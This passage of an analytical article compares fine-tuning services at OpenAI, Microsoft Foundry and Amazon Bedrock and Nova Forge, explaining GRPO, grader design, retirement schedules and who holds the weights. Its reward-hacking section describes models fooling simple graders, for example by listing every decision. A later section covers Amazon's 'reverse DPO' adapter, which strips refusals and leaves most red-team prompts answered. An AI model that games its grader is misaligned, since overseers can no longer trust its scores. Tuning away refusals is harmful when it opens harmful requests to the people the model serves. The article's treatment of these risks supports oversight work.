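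Safety is a less convincing explanation for the closure. Researchers have used OpenAI's own service to show that tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the company had a reason to worry. But it let existing customers keep training for eight months after the announcement, which would be strange if it thought the service was dangerous. Safety concerns might better explain why OpenAI didn't extend self-serve tuning to its newer, more capable models, though this too is inference.

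The most likely explanation is that better models removed much of the demand, and OpenAI decided that the rest didn't justify the cost of serving it.

### What remains for selected customers

A few customers may still have other options. The GPT-5 trial was by invitation, and Microsoft also lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview on its own platform. But OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base model. Unless OpenAI has made private arrangements, the models from that trial will shut down a month before the last self-serve ones.

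OpenAI has announced the end of the self-serve platform, but it hasn't announced the end of the custom programme that served SK Telecom and Harvey. A large customer might still be able to negotiate a similar project, though OpenAI hasn't said publicly that it is taking them on. For everyone else, the January dates still stood on December 4, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models about to close.

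### The six questions

| Question | OpenAI's self-serve service |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the base model and its stage? | OpenAI offers a short list of models it has already post-trained. Until October 2024 customers could also tune babbage-002 and davinci-002, which had only been through pre-training |
| Who defines a good answer? | The customer, through examples, preference pairs or a grader. The grader has to run inside OpenAI's system, which Google doesn't require |
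| Who chooses the algorithm? | OpenAI. The customer picks a method and adjusts settings such as the number of passes and the learning rate |
| Who can block the data or model? | OpenAI, which screens the training file and tests the finished model |
| Who holds the weights, and where do they run? | OpenAI, on its own servers. The customer gets a model name |
| Who switches the model off? | OpenAI, by shutting down the base model. The customer can delete its tuned version sooner |

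## Microsoft Foundry: customer-written graders and provider safety checks

Microsoft still lets some customers train models that OpenAI has withdrawn. On its Foundry platform, existing customers can continue to use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, and a few invited customers can use it on GPT-5. Customers decide what the training rewards by writing the grader. Microsoft decides whether to accept the data and whether to release the finished model.

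### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

Suppose the insurer wants o4-mini to decide claims. Microsoft asks for a training file and a validation file. Each line contains a claim, written as a conversation that ends with the user's turn, plus any extra fields the grader needs, such as the adjuster's decision. The model gets the claim without the decision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the adjuster's decision, but here the grader uses that decision to score the model's own answer.

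The job then repeats the same cycle many times. For each claim, the model writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour the high-scoring ones.

Microsoft doesn't disclose which algorithm it uses for the last step on o4-mini and GPT-5. The best-known published method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which Amazon uses on Bedrock. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

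advantage = (score − average score for the prompt) / standard deviation of those scores

Say the model writes four answers to one claim and the grader scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two successful answers and lowers it for every token in the other two.

A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful answer gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four scores are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim, so a model that always fails or always succeeds gains little from the training.

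GRPO also limits how much training changes the model. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, often 20%, since the model wrote the answer, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction. It usually also penalizes drift from the starting model, as RLHF does.

Foundry customers can't adjust most of this. They can set the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate, as in supervised fine-tuning, and choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. A "compute multiplier" controls how much computation the job uses to explore different answers. Microsoft offers no separate setting for the number of answers per prompt.

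### Writing a grader

Microsoft accepts one grader per job, though that grader can combine several others.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Gives 1 or 0, depending on whether the text equals or contains a reference | Very literal |
| Text similarity | Measures overlap with a reference text, using one of ten standard metrics | Mostly ignores meaning |
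| Model | Has another model score the answer, following the customer's instructions | Can score the same answer differently each time; the customer picks from Microsoft's list of models |
| Python | Runs the customer's own code | No network access, one processor core, 2 GB of memory, two minutes |
| Endpoint | Calls a server the customer chooses | In private preview, with no published interface |
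| Multigrader | Combines other graders' scores with a formula | Only as good as its parts |

The simple graders are easy to fool. If the right decision is "refer" and the insurer only checks that the answer contains that word, "do not refer" passes, and so does an answer that lists all three possible decisions. Similarity graders can also give a high score to an answer with the opposite meaning. "We will pay your claim" and "We will not pay your claim" differ by one word, and the pair scores 0.91 out of 1 on a common version of ROUGE-1, a metric that counts shared words.

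A model grader can assess meaning, but it costs more and its scores are less consistent. Microsoft (2026) recommends using the simplest grader that works for reinforcement fine-tuning, and using model graders only for open-ended qualities such as completeness or coherence. It added three GPT-4.1 models as graders in April 2026 and suggests starting with the cheapest, then switching to a more expensive one once the rubric is stable. The insurer should rescore some old answers when it switches, because the new grader may well score them differently.

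It should also check that the grader is still available. Microsoft has named five models for use as graders, and the standard versions of all five were due to retire by mid-October under its June 2026 schedule. Microsoft may have kept them running inside the training service, where customers can use them without their own deployment.

A Python grader gives the insurer the most freedom. Its code has no network access and can't query the policy database, so each training example has to include whatever policy wording the grader needs. But the code can give different mistakes different scores. For example, it could give 1 for the right decision, 0 for a wrong payment or refusal, and 0.7 for referring a claim that the adjuster settled without help. The model would then score better by referring any such claim that it had less than a 70% chance of getting right. By choosing the 0.7, whoever writes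 the grader is in effect deciding how many adjusters the insurer employs.

The insurer can test all this cheaply before the job starts. Microsoft provides one tool that checks a grader's configuration and another that runs the grader on sample answers. A sensible test would include some answers written to cheat.

### Averaging two scores, or multiplying them

Microsoft illustrates the multigrader with a task that needs both a summary and a label. For the insurer, these could be a summary of the claim and the decision to pay, refuse or refer. One grader measures the summary's similarity to a reference, from 0 to 1, and another gives the label 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula takes the average:

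score = (similarity + label) / 2

Suppose a good summary gets 0.9 for similarity and a poor one gets 0.1. For each of the four possible answers, the table shows the average and product of the two scores, and the advantage GRPO would give that answer if the model wrote all four for the same claim.

| Answer | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary, right label | 0.95 | +1.41 | 0.90 | +1.72 |
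| Poor summary, right label | 0.55 | +0.16 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Good summary, wrong label | 0.45 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| Poor summary, wrong label | 0.05 | −1.41 | 0.00 | −0.66 |

With the average, a poor summary with the right label scores only 0.10 higher than a good summary with the wrong label. Improving the summary adds 0.40 whether or not the label is right, so the model can raise its score by writing better summaries of claims it decides wrongly.

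Multiplying removes that incentive, because a better summary now adds 0.80 when the label is right and nothing when it is wrong. This seems much closer to what the insurer wants from a claims assistant, since a well-written summary of the wrong decision isn't useful.

However, multiplying gives the model less to learn from on hard claims. If every label it tries is wrong, every score is zero, whereas averaging would still favour the better summaries. In the group above, multiplying also makes the model less likely to give the answer with the right label and a poor summary, even though that answer is the second best of the four.

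The insurer could instead use label × (1 + similarity) / 2, which scores the four answers 0.95, 0.55, 0 and 0. Both answers with the right label then get positive advantages and those with the wrong label get negative ones, while the summary still affects the score. This is easy to write because Microsoft's formulas allow basic arithmetic and functions such as minimum and square root.

Microsoft's printed example doesn't work as shown. Both graders are applied to the model's entire output, and the label check requires an exact match, so only an answer containing nothing but the label can pass it. The insurer would need to make the model return the summary and label in separate fields and have each grader score only its own field. It also has to define that format in the job, or graders that refer to the fields will fail. Microsoft warns that if a grader refers to a field missing from the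 training data, the job can fail silently or score answers incorrectly.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. The similarity metric in the example, BLEU, counts short runs of words shared with the reference, and two good summaries may share few of them. If good summaries typically score 0.3 and poor ones 0.1, replacing a poor summary with a good one adds only 0.10 to the average, while correcting the label adds 0.50.

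### Spotting reward hacking

During training, Microsoft reports separate average scores for the training and validation claims. Both should generally rise. Microsoft says that if they diverge significantly, the model may be reward hacking and the grader probably needs more work.

Suppose the training average rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the validation average rises only from 0.58 to 0.62. The model has learned something that earns points on the training claims but doesn't carry over to the validation claims. Perhaps one office referred nearly all of its claims, and the model has learned to recognise that office's letterhead, which doesn't help if the validation claims come from other offices.

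This test can give a false alarm, because a gap can also come from ordinary overfitting, where the model has memorised details of the training claims without exploiting any flaw in the grader. More seriously, the test can miss such a flaw, because the same grader scores both sets. If listing all three decisions earns an undeserved high score on the training claims, it will do the same on the validation claims, and the two averages will rise together.

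Microsoft's April guidance therefore includes a more useful warning sign: scores improve while the answers get visibly worse. To catch this, the insurer could have an adjuster read 50 answers at each checkpoint without seeing the scores, or run a second grader that isn't used in training.

Microsoft also reports the average number of reasoning tokens. The model may learn to reach the same score with less reasoning, or a higher score by reasoning longer. The insurer should watch this figure too, because longer reasoning makes the finished assistant slower and usually more expensive to run.

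The risk grows when the model can use tools, meaning outside programs it calls while working on an answer. Microsoft introduced training with tools for GPT-5 in December 2025. A claims assistant, for example, might look up a policy and then record a decision. If the grader only checks that a lookup took place, the model can look up the wrong policy and still earn the points. Microsoft suggests giving partial credit for several aspects of the work and explicitly requiring critical steps, such as a lookup before any change to a record. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat a grader also behaved worse in other situations.

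### What Microsoft checks

Microsoft screens the data before training and tests the finished model before deployment, in both cases for violence, hate, sexual material and self-harm. If either check fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories.

Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run that fails either check. It runs the tests in a private workspace in the customer's region and keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. This helps protect confidentiality, but it limits what the customer can learn from a failure. The customer may be told that a model scored too high for violence, for example, but not which answers caused the problem.

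Permission to modify the content filters on a deployed model doesn't extend to these earlier checks, as one customer found.

Ayala (2025) posted *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* on Microsoft's public forum ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). Ayala's organisation had permission to modify its content filters and was trying to train a model for a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The job failed because Microsoft's screening flagged training examples, apparently 70 of them, for violence. Ayala wrote that these examples were essential to the classifier and asked whether the organisation could change the checks on training as well.

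Microsoft's documentation rules this out for the GPT-4o and GPT-4 models it covers. Ayala didn't say what the classifier was for, but any system meant to recognise threats or violent posts has to learn from examples of them. An insurer that handles assault claims would also need to train its system on descriptions of violence.

In this case the flagged examples were in the validation file, so Microsoft evidently screens that file as well as the training file. Validation data is used to measure how well training is going and doesn't normally change the model's weights, so the model would not have learned from these examples.

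One reasonable argument for checking tuned models more strictly than individual requests is that training can weaken a model's refusals across many subjects at once, and filters will miss some of the harmful output that results. But this mainly supports testing the finished model. Screening the training data blocks a classifier that only outputs "violent" or "not violent", which would probably be harmless. Manual review would be a sensible exception for customers whose use of violent material Microsoft has already approved.

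The screening may also miss harmful training. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the prompts may be innocent while the grader rewards something harmful, and Microsoft's description of its checks covers the data and the finished model but not the grader. It is also unclear whether o4-mini and GPT-5 go through the same tests as the older models. None of the four categories covers bad decisions, so the insurer's assistant could pass every check even if training with the grader had taught it to refuse valid claims politely.

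### Access, cost and retirement dates

Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini in May 2025. It presented DraftWise, a legal software company, as an early success, with a 30% improvement in the quality of its search results, but didn't explain how DraftWise had measured this. The service became generally available that autumn (Microsoft, 2025).

GPT-5 followed in May 2026, when Microsoft moved reinforcement fine-tuning of that model from private preview to what it calls "gated" general availability. Customers still need an invitation, which they must request from their Microsoft account team.

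Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job when the total cost of training and grading reaches $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but a resumed job has no further spending limit. The pause limits losses when a job goes wrong overnight, though a badly written grader can still cost the customer $5,000. Microsoft recommends starting with 10 to 100 examples and measuring the untuned model first.

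For existing customers, Microsoft keeps tuned models running for about a year after it retires the standard version. Microsoft gave these dates in its June 2026 schedule:

| Model | Standard version retires | Existing customers can train until at least | Tuned versions run until |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4o mini | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | October 14, 2026 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
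| o4-mini | October 16, 2026 | April 16, 2027 | October 16, 2027 |
| GPT-5 | February 6, 2027 | Not listed | Not listed |

In February, Microsoft gave March 31, 2027 as the date for GPT-4o, and the date is now six months later. An insurer with a tuned GPT-4o can therefore keep it running more than eight months longer on Foundry than at OpenAI, up from eleven weeks under the February date. For o4-mini, the difference is almost a year.

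But these extensions only help customers who started early enough, because new customers can't train a model after its standard version retires. OpenAI switched off tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on October 23, 2026, nine days after Microsoft was due to close that model to new customers. If the insurer waited for OpenAI's shutdown before taking its training file to Microsoft, it was too late to train the model there.

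When Microsoft extended training for the GPT-4o models, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions. That is heavy use by a modest number of customers, which fits the idea that tuning matters a lot to a few companies and very little to the rest.

Microsoft says it doesn't grant customers exceptions to its retirement dates, and it reserves the right to retire a model sooner for security or compliance reasons. Under the general rule, training for tuned versions of GPT-5 ends no earlier than the standard version retires. If Microsoft follows the pattern of its other models, the tuned versions would run until about February 2028, but as of June it hadn't committed to that.

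### Programmed training and the Ignite announcements

In November 2026, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft announced Programmed Training, a service that gives customers much more control over training. The customer writes the training loop and Foundry runs the GPUs (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). The service is in public preview.

Programmed Training looks like the next version of a service Microsoft had been developing for some months, though Microsoft may have changed the details. Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems*, published in June 2026, describes a service built on three commands, and in October its *AI on Azure* listed "interactive training" as a preview for teams that need lower-level control.

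In the June version, a command called *sample* makes the model write answers. *Forward_backward* calculates how the weights should change, given those answers and the values the customer attaches to them. *Optim_step* makes the change. The insurer's own program runs between these commands, so the insurer could score answers on its own computers, using its policy database, and calculate the advantages with any formula. Unlike a customer running an ordinary o4-mini job, the insurer would choose the algorithm.

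Microsoft's June post includes an example of what this allows. A method called ECHO, from Microsoft Research, trains a model that uses tools to predict what the tools will return, as well as to choose good actions. It adds one term to the usual objective:

loss = GRPO loss on the model's actions + λ × prediction loss on the tools' responses

In one recorded session, 89% of the tokens the model could have learned from were tool responses, which standard training ignores. Microsoft reports that ECHO barely changed the scores during training but roughly doubled the success rate on unseen tasks in TerminalBench-2.0, a test of command-line work. The new term's weight, λ, has to stay small. One model's training collapsed with λ at 0.05 but was stable at 0.005. Customers who write their own training loop bear the risk of choosing such values badly.

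Microsoft ran ECHO on this service with a small open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba and with its own MAI-Reasoning-1-Flash. Microsoft hasn't demonstrated the same freedom with OpenAI's models. Since December 2025, it has also offered ordinary managed tuning for the open-weight models Ministral-3B and Qwen3 32B.

Microsoft offers large customers a more guided route called Frontier Tuning, announced at its Build conference in 2026. According to The Decoder, customers adapt Microsoft's MAI models using reinforcement learning environments, which are practice versions of their own workflows. Early users include McKinsey and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Microsoft directs interested companies to its engineers or their account team, so Frontier Tuning is closer to OpenAI's custom programme than to a self-serve product.

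Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage*, published on November 17, makes the commercial case for customising models. It argues that since every organisation can now use the same leading models, a company's advantage has to come from its data, expertise and definition of success. It also argues that companies' expertise should not "deepen their dependence on any one AI lab".

Much of this is true. An insurer with a good grader, well-chosen claims and a reliable test can reuse them to train each new model as older ones are retired. OpenAI's customers lost their tuned models but could keep their graders, examples and tests. The argument is less convincing about dependence, because a customer that builds its training, testing and hosting around Foundry may find it easier to change models but harder to leave Microsoft.

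The grader may be more useful for improving an assistant's instructions than for training the model. Foundry has an optimiser that rewrites the instructions and tool descriptions and keeps the versions that score best. In Microsoft's June example, it raised a customer-support assistant's rubric score from 0.60 to 0.92 without changing the weights. This is a vendor's demonstration, and an optimiser can exploit a flawed rubric just as training can. But the optimiser takes minutes, and Microsoft recommends trying it before training.

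Microsoft is also adding ways to run tuned models. In *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (October 2026), Microsoft announced a preview in which several LoRA adapters share one deployment, so the insurer could run separate adapters for motor and home claims without paying for two sets of chips. Another preview lets selected customers run open-weight models on their own clusters. Neither option covers a tuned o4-mini or GPT-5, which stay on Microsoft's service.

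### The six questions

| Question | o4-mini and GPT-5 | Customer-written training |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the base model and its stage? | Microsoft offers two models that OpenAI has already post-trained, one closed to new customers and one by invitation | Microsoft decides which models to support; it has shown a Qwen model and one of its own |
| Who defines a good answer? | The customer, through a grader that normally runs inside Microsoft's system | The customer, with code that can run on its own computers |
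| Who chooses the algorithm? | Microsoft, which doesn't name it | The customer |
| Who can block the data or model? | Microsoft, though it has published details of its checks only for older models | Microsoft controls the service, but hasn't published separate checks for this kind of training |
| Who holds the weights, and where do they run? | Microsoft, on its own machines; the customer has exclusive use of the tuned version | Microsoft during training; where the weights can go afterwards depends on the model |
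| Who switches the model off? | Microsoft, usually about a year after it retires the standard version | Microsoft on its own service; the customer, if it can run the weights elsewhere |

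## Amazon Bedrock and Nova Forge: tuning finished and unfinished models

Amazon launched two tuning services in the first week of December 2025. One adds reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock, where customers start from a finished model. The other, Nova Forge, lets customers start from one of Amazon's Nova models before Amazon has finished training it. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told Axios (*Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips*) that customers kept asking for a model that "actually just understands my data".

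### Reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock

Bedrock follows the training cycle described for Microsoft's Foundry, with GRPO as the algorithm. It differs mainly in where prompts can come from and where the scoring code runs.

Bedrock customers can store the requests their applications send and the answers they receive. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, they can then select those logs as training data instead of preparing a new file. If the insurer has been running an untuned Nova 2 Lite for six months, it already has thousands of real claims in the same form the tuned model will receive. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a limit of 20,000 prompts, and AWS suggests starting with 100 to 200.

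The logs contain the old model's recommendation but not the adjuster's eventual decision, so the insurer needs another source for it. Its scoring code runs on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs, and could look the decision up in the claims database. AWS advises keeping such calls to a minimum, since the code may run thousands of times in one job. Foundry's Python grader can't make these calls because it has no network access.

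The insurer can have a judging model assess tone, and AWS supplies seven templates for reward functions. AWS tells customers to be concerned if the average reward gets stuck below 0.15 during training or if rewards become more variable over time.

When the job finishes, the customer deploys the model privately and can compare its answers with the base model's. AWS says it doesn't use customers' training data or custom models to improve its public models.

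### What the 66% figure means

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) advertises "66% accuracy gains on average over base models". Neither that announcement nor the longer launch post gives the tasks, their number or the scores before and after training. Amazon presumably tested Nova 2 Lite, the only model the service supported at launch.

Amazon's wording also varies. Its user guide gives the gain as "up to 66% on average", while AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* gives it as "up to 66%". If 66% was the best result rather than the average, most customers should expect less.

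If Amazon's 66% figure is an average of relative gains, tasks with low starting scores can dominate it. A model that goes from 30% to 50% accuracy gains 20 percentage points, which is a relative gain of about 66%. A task that starts above about 60% can't gain that much, because its score would have to pass 100%. If one score rose from 10% to 23% and another from 80% to 81.6%, the relative gains would be 130% and 2%, which average 66%. If Amazon meant percentage points instead, the base model's average score can't have been higher than 34%.

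The figure also compares the tuned model with the untuned one. The insurer would want to know whether reinforcement fine-tuning beats a better prompt, supervised fine-tuning on the same claims, or a larger model. The figure doesn't show that, and I see little reason to use it in a budget.

### Open-weight models, but no Claude

In February 2026, Amazon extended the service to two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. According to AWS's announcement, customers can start tuning jobs through an OpenAI-compatible interface, test intermediate checkpoints and keep the best one.

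Compatibility with OpenAI's interface became more useful in May, when OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service. OpenAI customers can keep much of their code for uploading files and starting jobs, though they would have to move their graders to Lambda. AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* ends with the customer calling the tuned model on Bedrock and includes no step for downloading it. A customer who wants the weights can tune an open-weight model on SageMaker instead.

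Customers can't currently tune any Claude model on Bedrock. Amazon opened tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in November 2024. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists it as the only tunable Claude model, available in one region, Oregon. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Claude 3 Haiku entered "Legacy" status in Oregon on March 10, 2026, which ended new tuning jobs, and that Amazon withdrew it on September 10.

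The same check rules out nine of the list's 15 models, which are either Legacy or gone: Claude 3 Haiku, all seven of Meta's Llama models and Amazon's image generator Nova Canvas. The remaining six are all Amazon's own, so customers who chose Bedrock for its range of developers have much less choice when they want to tune a model.

Bedrock also stops training earlier than Foundry. Microsoft lets existing customers train some models for six months after the standard version retires. On Bedrock, customers can't start new training jobs once a model becomes Legacy, usually six months before its withdrawal. The insurer could keep using a model it had already tuned during the Legacy period, but the price may rise after three months, and it may lose access if the model sits idle for 15 days. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* allows a Legacy period of either six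 months or 45 days. The insurer should check which applies before it picks a base model, because 45 days is not long to retrain and test a claims assistant.

### Starting from an unfinished model

Nova Forge runs on SageMaker and offers checkpoints from the pre-training, mid-training and post-training stages of Nova's training. Developers use more specialised material in mid-training. At launch, customers could build on Nova 2 Lite and get early access to two larger models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025).

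| Checkpoint | What the insurer might bring |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Decades of claims files, manuals and policy wordings, as plain text |
| Mid-trained | A smaller body of text, adjusters' written reasoning, or a very large set of claims paired with decisions |
| Post-trained | A modest set of such pairs, or prompts and a reward function |

Amazon's argument for starting early depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. In its simplest form, a step is:

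new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient shows how the error changes as the weights change, and η (eta) is the learning rate. If η is ten times as large, the same claims file moves the weights ten times as far.

In a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Karan Bhandarkar, a product manager at Amazon, explained that developers normally raise the learning rate at the start of training, keep it fairly high for most of the run and then lower it while the model trains on the best data. He said the base models anyone can download generally come from after the rate has been lowered, when a model has largely settled. Nova's pre-trained checkpoint comes from before that point, so training it on a large body of new text can still have a big effect.

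Large steps also do more damage. A model trained hard on claims files may get worse at arithmetic or at following instructions, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Amazon's remedy is to let customers mix its own curated training data with theirs. In effect, the training then minimises:

loss = (1 − m) × loss on the customer's data + m × loss on Amazon's data

Here m is the share of training that uses Amazon's data. When m is zero, training doesn't penalize the model for getting worse at arithmetic, as long as it gets better at predicting claims files. When m is 0.3, getting worse at arithmetic raises the loss. But only 70% of the training uses the insurer's data, so the insurer has to pay for more training or accept that the model learns less about claims.

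Customers can mix their data with Amazon's at every stage and choose Amazon's datasets by subject. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* claims that mixing "significantly reduces" forgetting compared with training on the customer's data alone, but gives no figures. Bhandarkar's one example from inside Amazon in the talk was a retail team that started from the pre-trained checkpoint and improved on its production model by about 10% on a test of shopping tasks. The result is encouraging, but the team had an enormous amount of data and close access to the people who built Nova.

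### Scoring whole tasks on the customer's systems

Forge customers can also run reinforcement learning against their own software. This matters most when a task takes several steps, such as when an assistant has to read a claim, look up the policy and request a missing repair estimate before deciding.

AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes an arrangement in which Amazon's training system has the insurer's software run a practice claim. The software passes the claim to the model, carries out each lookup the model requests and returns the result, until the model reaches a decision. The software then scores the whole attempt and sends the record to Amazon's system, which updates the weights. The insurer would want to run the lookups on a copy of its policy database, because a half-trained model will make some strange requests.

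Amazon contrasts this with an "industry standard" of short Python files, which understates what competitors offer, since Google already lets customers score answers at their own web address. Forge goes further by letting the customer run the entire multi-step exchange, including scoring that takes longer than Lambda's 15-minute limit. Amazon gives detailed instructions only to subscribers, so a customer can't fully plan the engineering before signing up.

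### Why an early start leaves more safety work

Nova's refusals come from post-training, and AWS's *Teaching models to forget* explains that prompting alone can't overcome them. AWS's *Responsible use*, which covers the first generation of Nova, says Amazon moderates content that promotes or facilitates violence, self-harm, drugs or alcohol, among other subjects. A cautious model may therefore refuse a legitimate request about a claim.

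An insurer that starts from the finished model has to overcome those habits in training. If it starts from the pre-trained checkpoint, which has few of them, its own examples help shape the model's basic way of responding to people.

But the model also lacks the refusals the insurer would want to keep. Someone has to teach it what to do when a claimant mentions suicide, or when an employee asks for a pretext to reject a valid claim, and then test whether it learned. Amazon can do that work for the Nova models it finishes itself, but not in advance for a model that the insurer finishes.

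The insurer could train an early checkpoint on its claims files and then mix Amazon's instruction data into the supervised fine-tuning. Amazon says this mixing helps preserve both safety and general skills. It should help, but the insurer would still have to check the result. The software company WorkOS likewise concludes that custom models shift responsibility for safety onto the businesses that build them. Amazon's guidance already requires customers to arrange human oversight where Nova contributes to consequential decisions, which surely include refusing an insurance claim.

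### The Responsible AI Toolkit

Forge comes with a Responsible AI Toolkit. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, the toolkit can be used to train a model to follow Amazon's guidelines and to moderate its answers once it is in use. Customers can also adjust the settings for safety, security and sensitive content.

Amazon has published the most detail about one set of controls, its customisable content moderation settings. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) introduced them for the first-generation Nova Lite and Nova Pro. Customers with an approved business need can loosen moderation in four areas:

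- safety, which includes weapons, dangerous activities and controlled substances
- sensitive content, such as profanity, nudity and bullying
- fairness, which covers bias and culture
- security, meaning malware and other malicious content

Protections for children and privacy stay on regardless of the customer's business. AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* tells Forge customers to ask their account manager whether they qualify.

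An approved customer receives a LoRA adapter that Amazon has trained to undo some of Nova's refusals. Amazon calls the method reverse DPO. It uses the DPO formula from Google's preference tuning, but puts a useful answer in the preferred position and the refusal in the rejected one:

loss = −ln σ(β × [d(answer) − d(refusal)])

An older method, negative preference optimisation, trains the model away from the refusal without showing it what to write instead. In Amazon's test, the model trained with reverse DPO favoured the useful answers almost every time by about the thirtieth training step, while the older method had made little progress.

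Amazon then measured how often Nova 2 Lite refused to answer, with and without the adapter:

| Type of prompt | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 87% | 33% |
| Sensitive content | 79% | 34% |
| Fairness | 52% | 24% |
| Security | 92% | 46% |
| "Red team" | 98% | 47% |

Scores for instruction following, mathematics and coding each fell by less than two percentage points, so the adapter changes refusals without much harm to general ability.

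The adapter may also remove refusals that customers would want to keep. Amazon counted every refusal, whether or not the request was legitimate. Red-team prompts are normally written to provoke harmful answers, and the adapted model answered more than half of them. Amazon also says that the model behaves identically in areas the customer didn't ask to change, but it reports no test of this. An insurer that only wanted frank discussion of drugs and injuries should check whether the model will also write malware.

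Amazon points customers who want to experiment with the method to SageMaker's DPO training, which works on Nova and more than 20 open-weight models. Amazon's approval process therefore limits access to the ready-made adapter and the matching change in Nova's output filter more than it limits use of the technique.

Amazon can still intervene after deployment. Under AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, it may run automated classifiers on a Forge model's inputs and outputs, though no human at Amazon reads them. If the classifiers find a likely breach of Amazon's policies, Amazon may ask the customer to explain, and can suspend access if the customer doesn't respond or won't comply.

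### Results and price

AWS's sales page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, includes several testimonials. The chip maker GlobalFoundries says its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on matching function calls and by 16 on writing new code. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company, says its version beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 20–50% at predicting the properties of molecules.

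Reddit says it is replacing several content moderation models with one. In the conference talk, Rosa Català of Reddit reported that precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, had risen by 26 percentage points. The new model also missed 25% fewer threats. Improving both at once is difficult because a moderation system can usually catch more threats by flagging more posts, but this tends to lower precision.

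These are the customers' own claims, and Amazon chose which ones to publish. GlobalFoundries and Nimbus compared their own models with general-purpose models that had no access to the companies' data. Both general-purpose models are now old, and Amazon withdrew Sonnet 4 from most Bedrock regions in October 2026.

More importantly, none of these results isolates the benefit of an early checkpoint. Nimbus describes supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, which customers can do without Forge. To justify the subscription, a customer would need to train one model from an early checkpoint and another from the finished Nova on the same data, then compare them.

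Amazon told CNBC at launch that a Forge subscription would cost $100,000 a year, SiliconANGLE reported. That would cover 20 of Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, each run until it pauses at $5,000. SiliconANGLE didn't report whether the fee included computing, which could add substantially to the cost for anyone training on decades of documents.

### Can a custom Nova model leave Amazon?

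Amazon promises on its sales page that "Every model you build stays yours". For a custom Nova model, this seems to mean that nobody else can use it, but it doesn't mean that the customer can take it elsewhere.

A training job saves the new weights in a storage bucket that AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* calls "service-managed" and its *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* calls "Amazon-owned". The customer can import the model into Bedrock, but only if the weights are in that bucket, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*. To delete the weights, the customer has to contact Amazon's support staff (*Amazon Nova customization FAQs*).

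AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* also bars customers from logging in to the main training machine, citing security controls, and from merging several adapters into one model.

None of these pages offers a way to download the weights, and WorkOS says Amazon doesn't provide them. WorkOS also says a Forge model can run only on Bedrock, but that is out of date. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* describes a second option, which gives customers more control over the hardware but is also an Amazon service. Customers can therefore move a custom Nova model between Amazon's services but can't take it elsewhere.

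Amazon has an obvious reason to withhold the weights, since a fully tuned Nova contains Amazon's work as well as the customer's, and Amazon can't hand over one without the other. But the restriction affects Forge customers more than those who have tuned a finished model on a few hundred examples. An insurer that has trained Nova on decades of claims files would have to pay for all that training again at another provider. If it wants weights it can keep, it would do better to start from an open-weight model such as Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1 (Amazon, 2026).

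### The six questions

| Question | Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning | Nova Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the base model and its stage? | Amazon offers one Nova model and two open-weight models, all post-trained | Amazon offers Nova models; the customer chooses a pre-trained, mid-trained or post-trained checkpoint |
| Who defines a good answer? | The customer, through its own code or instructions to a judging model | The customer, through text, examples and scoring on its own systems |
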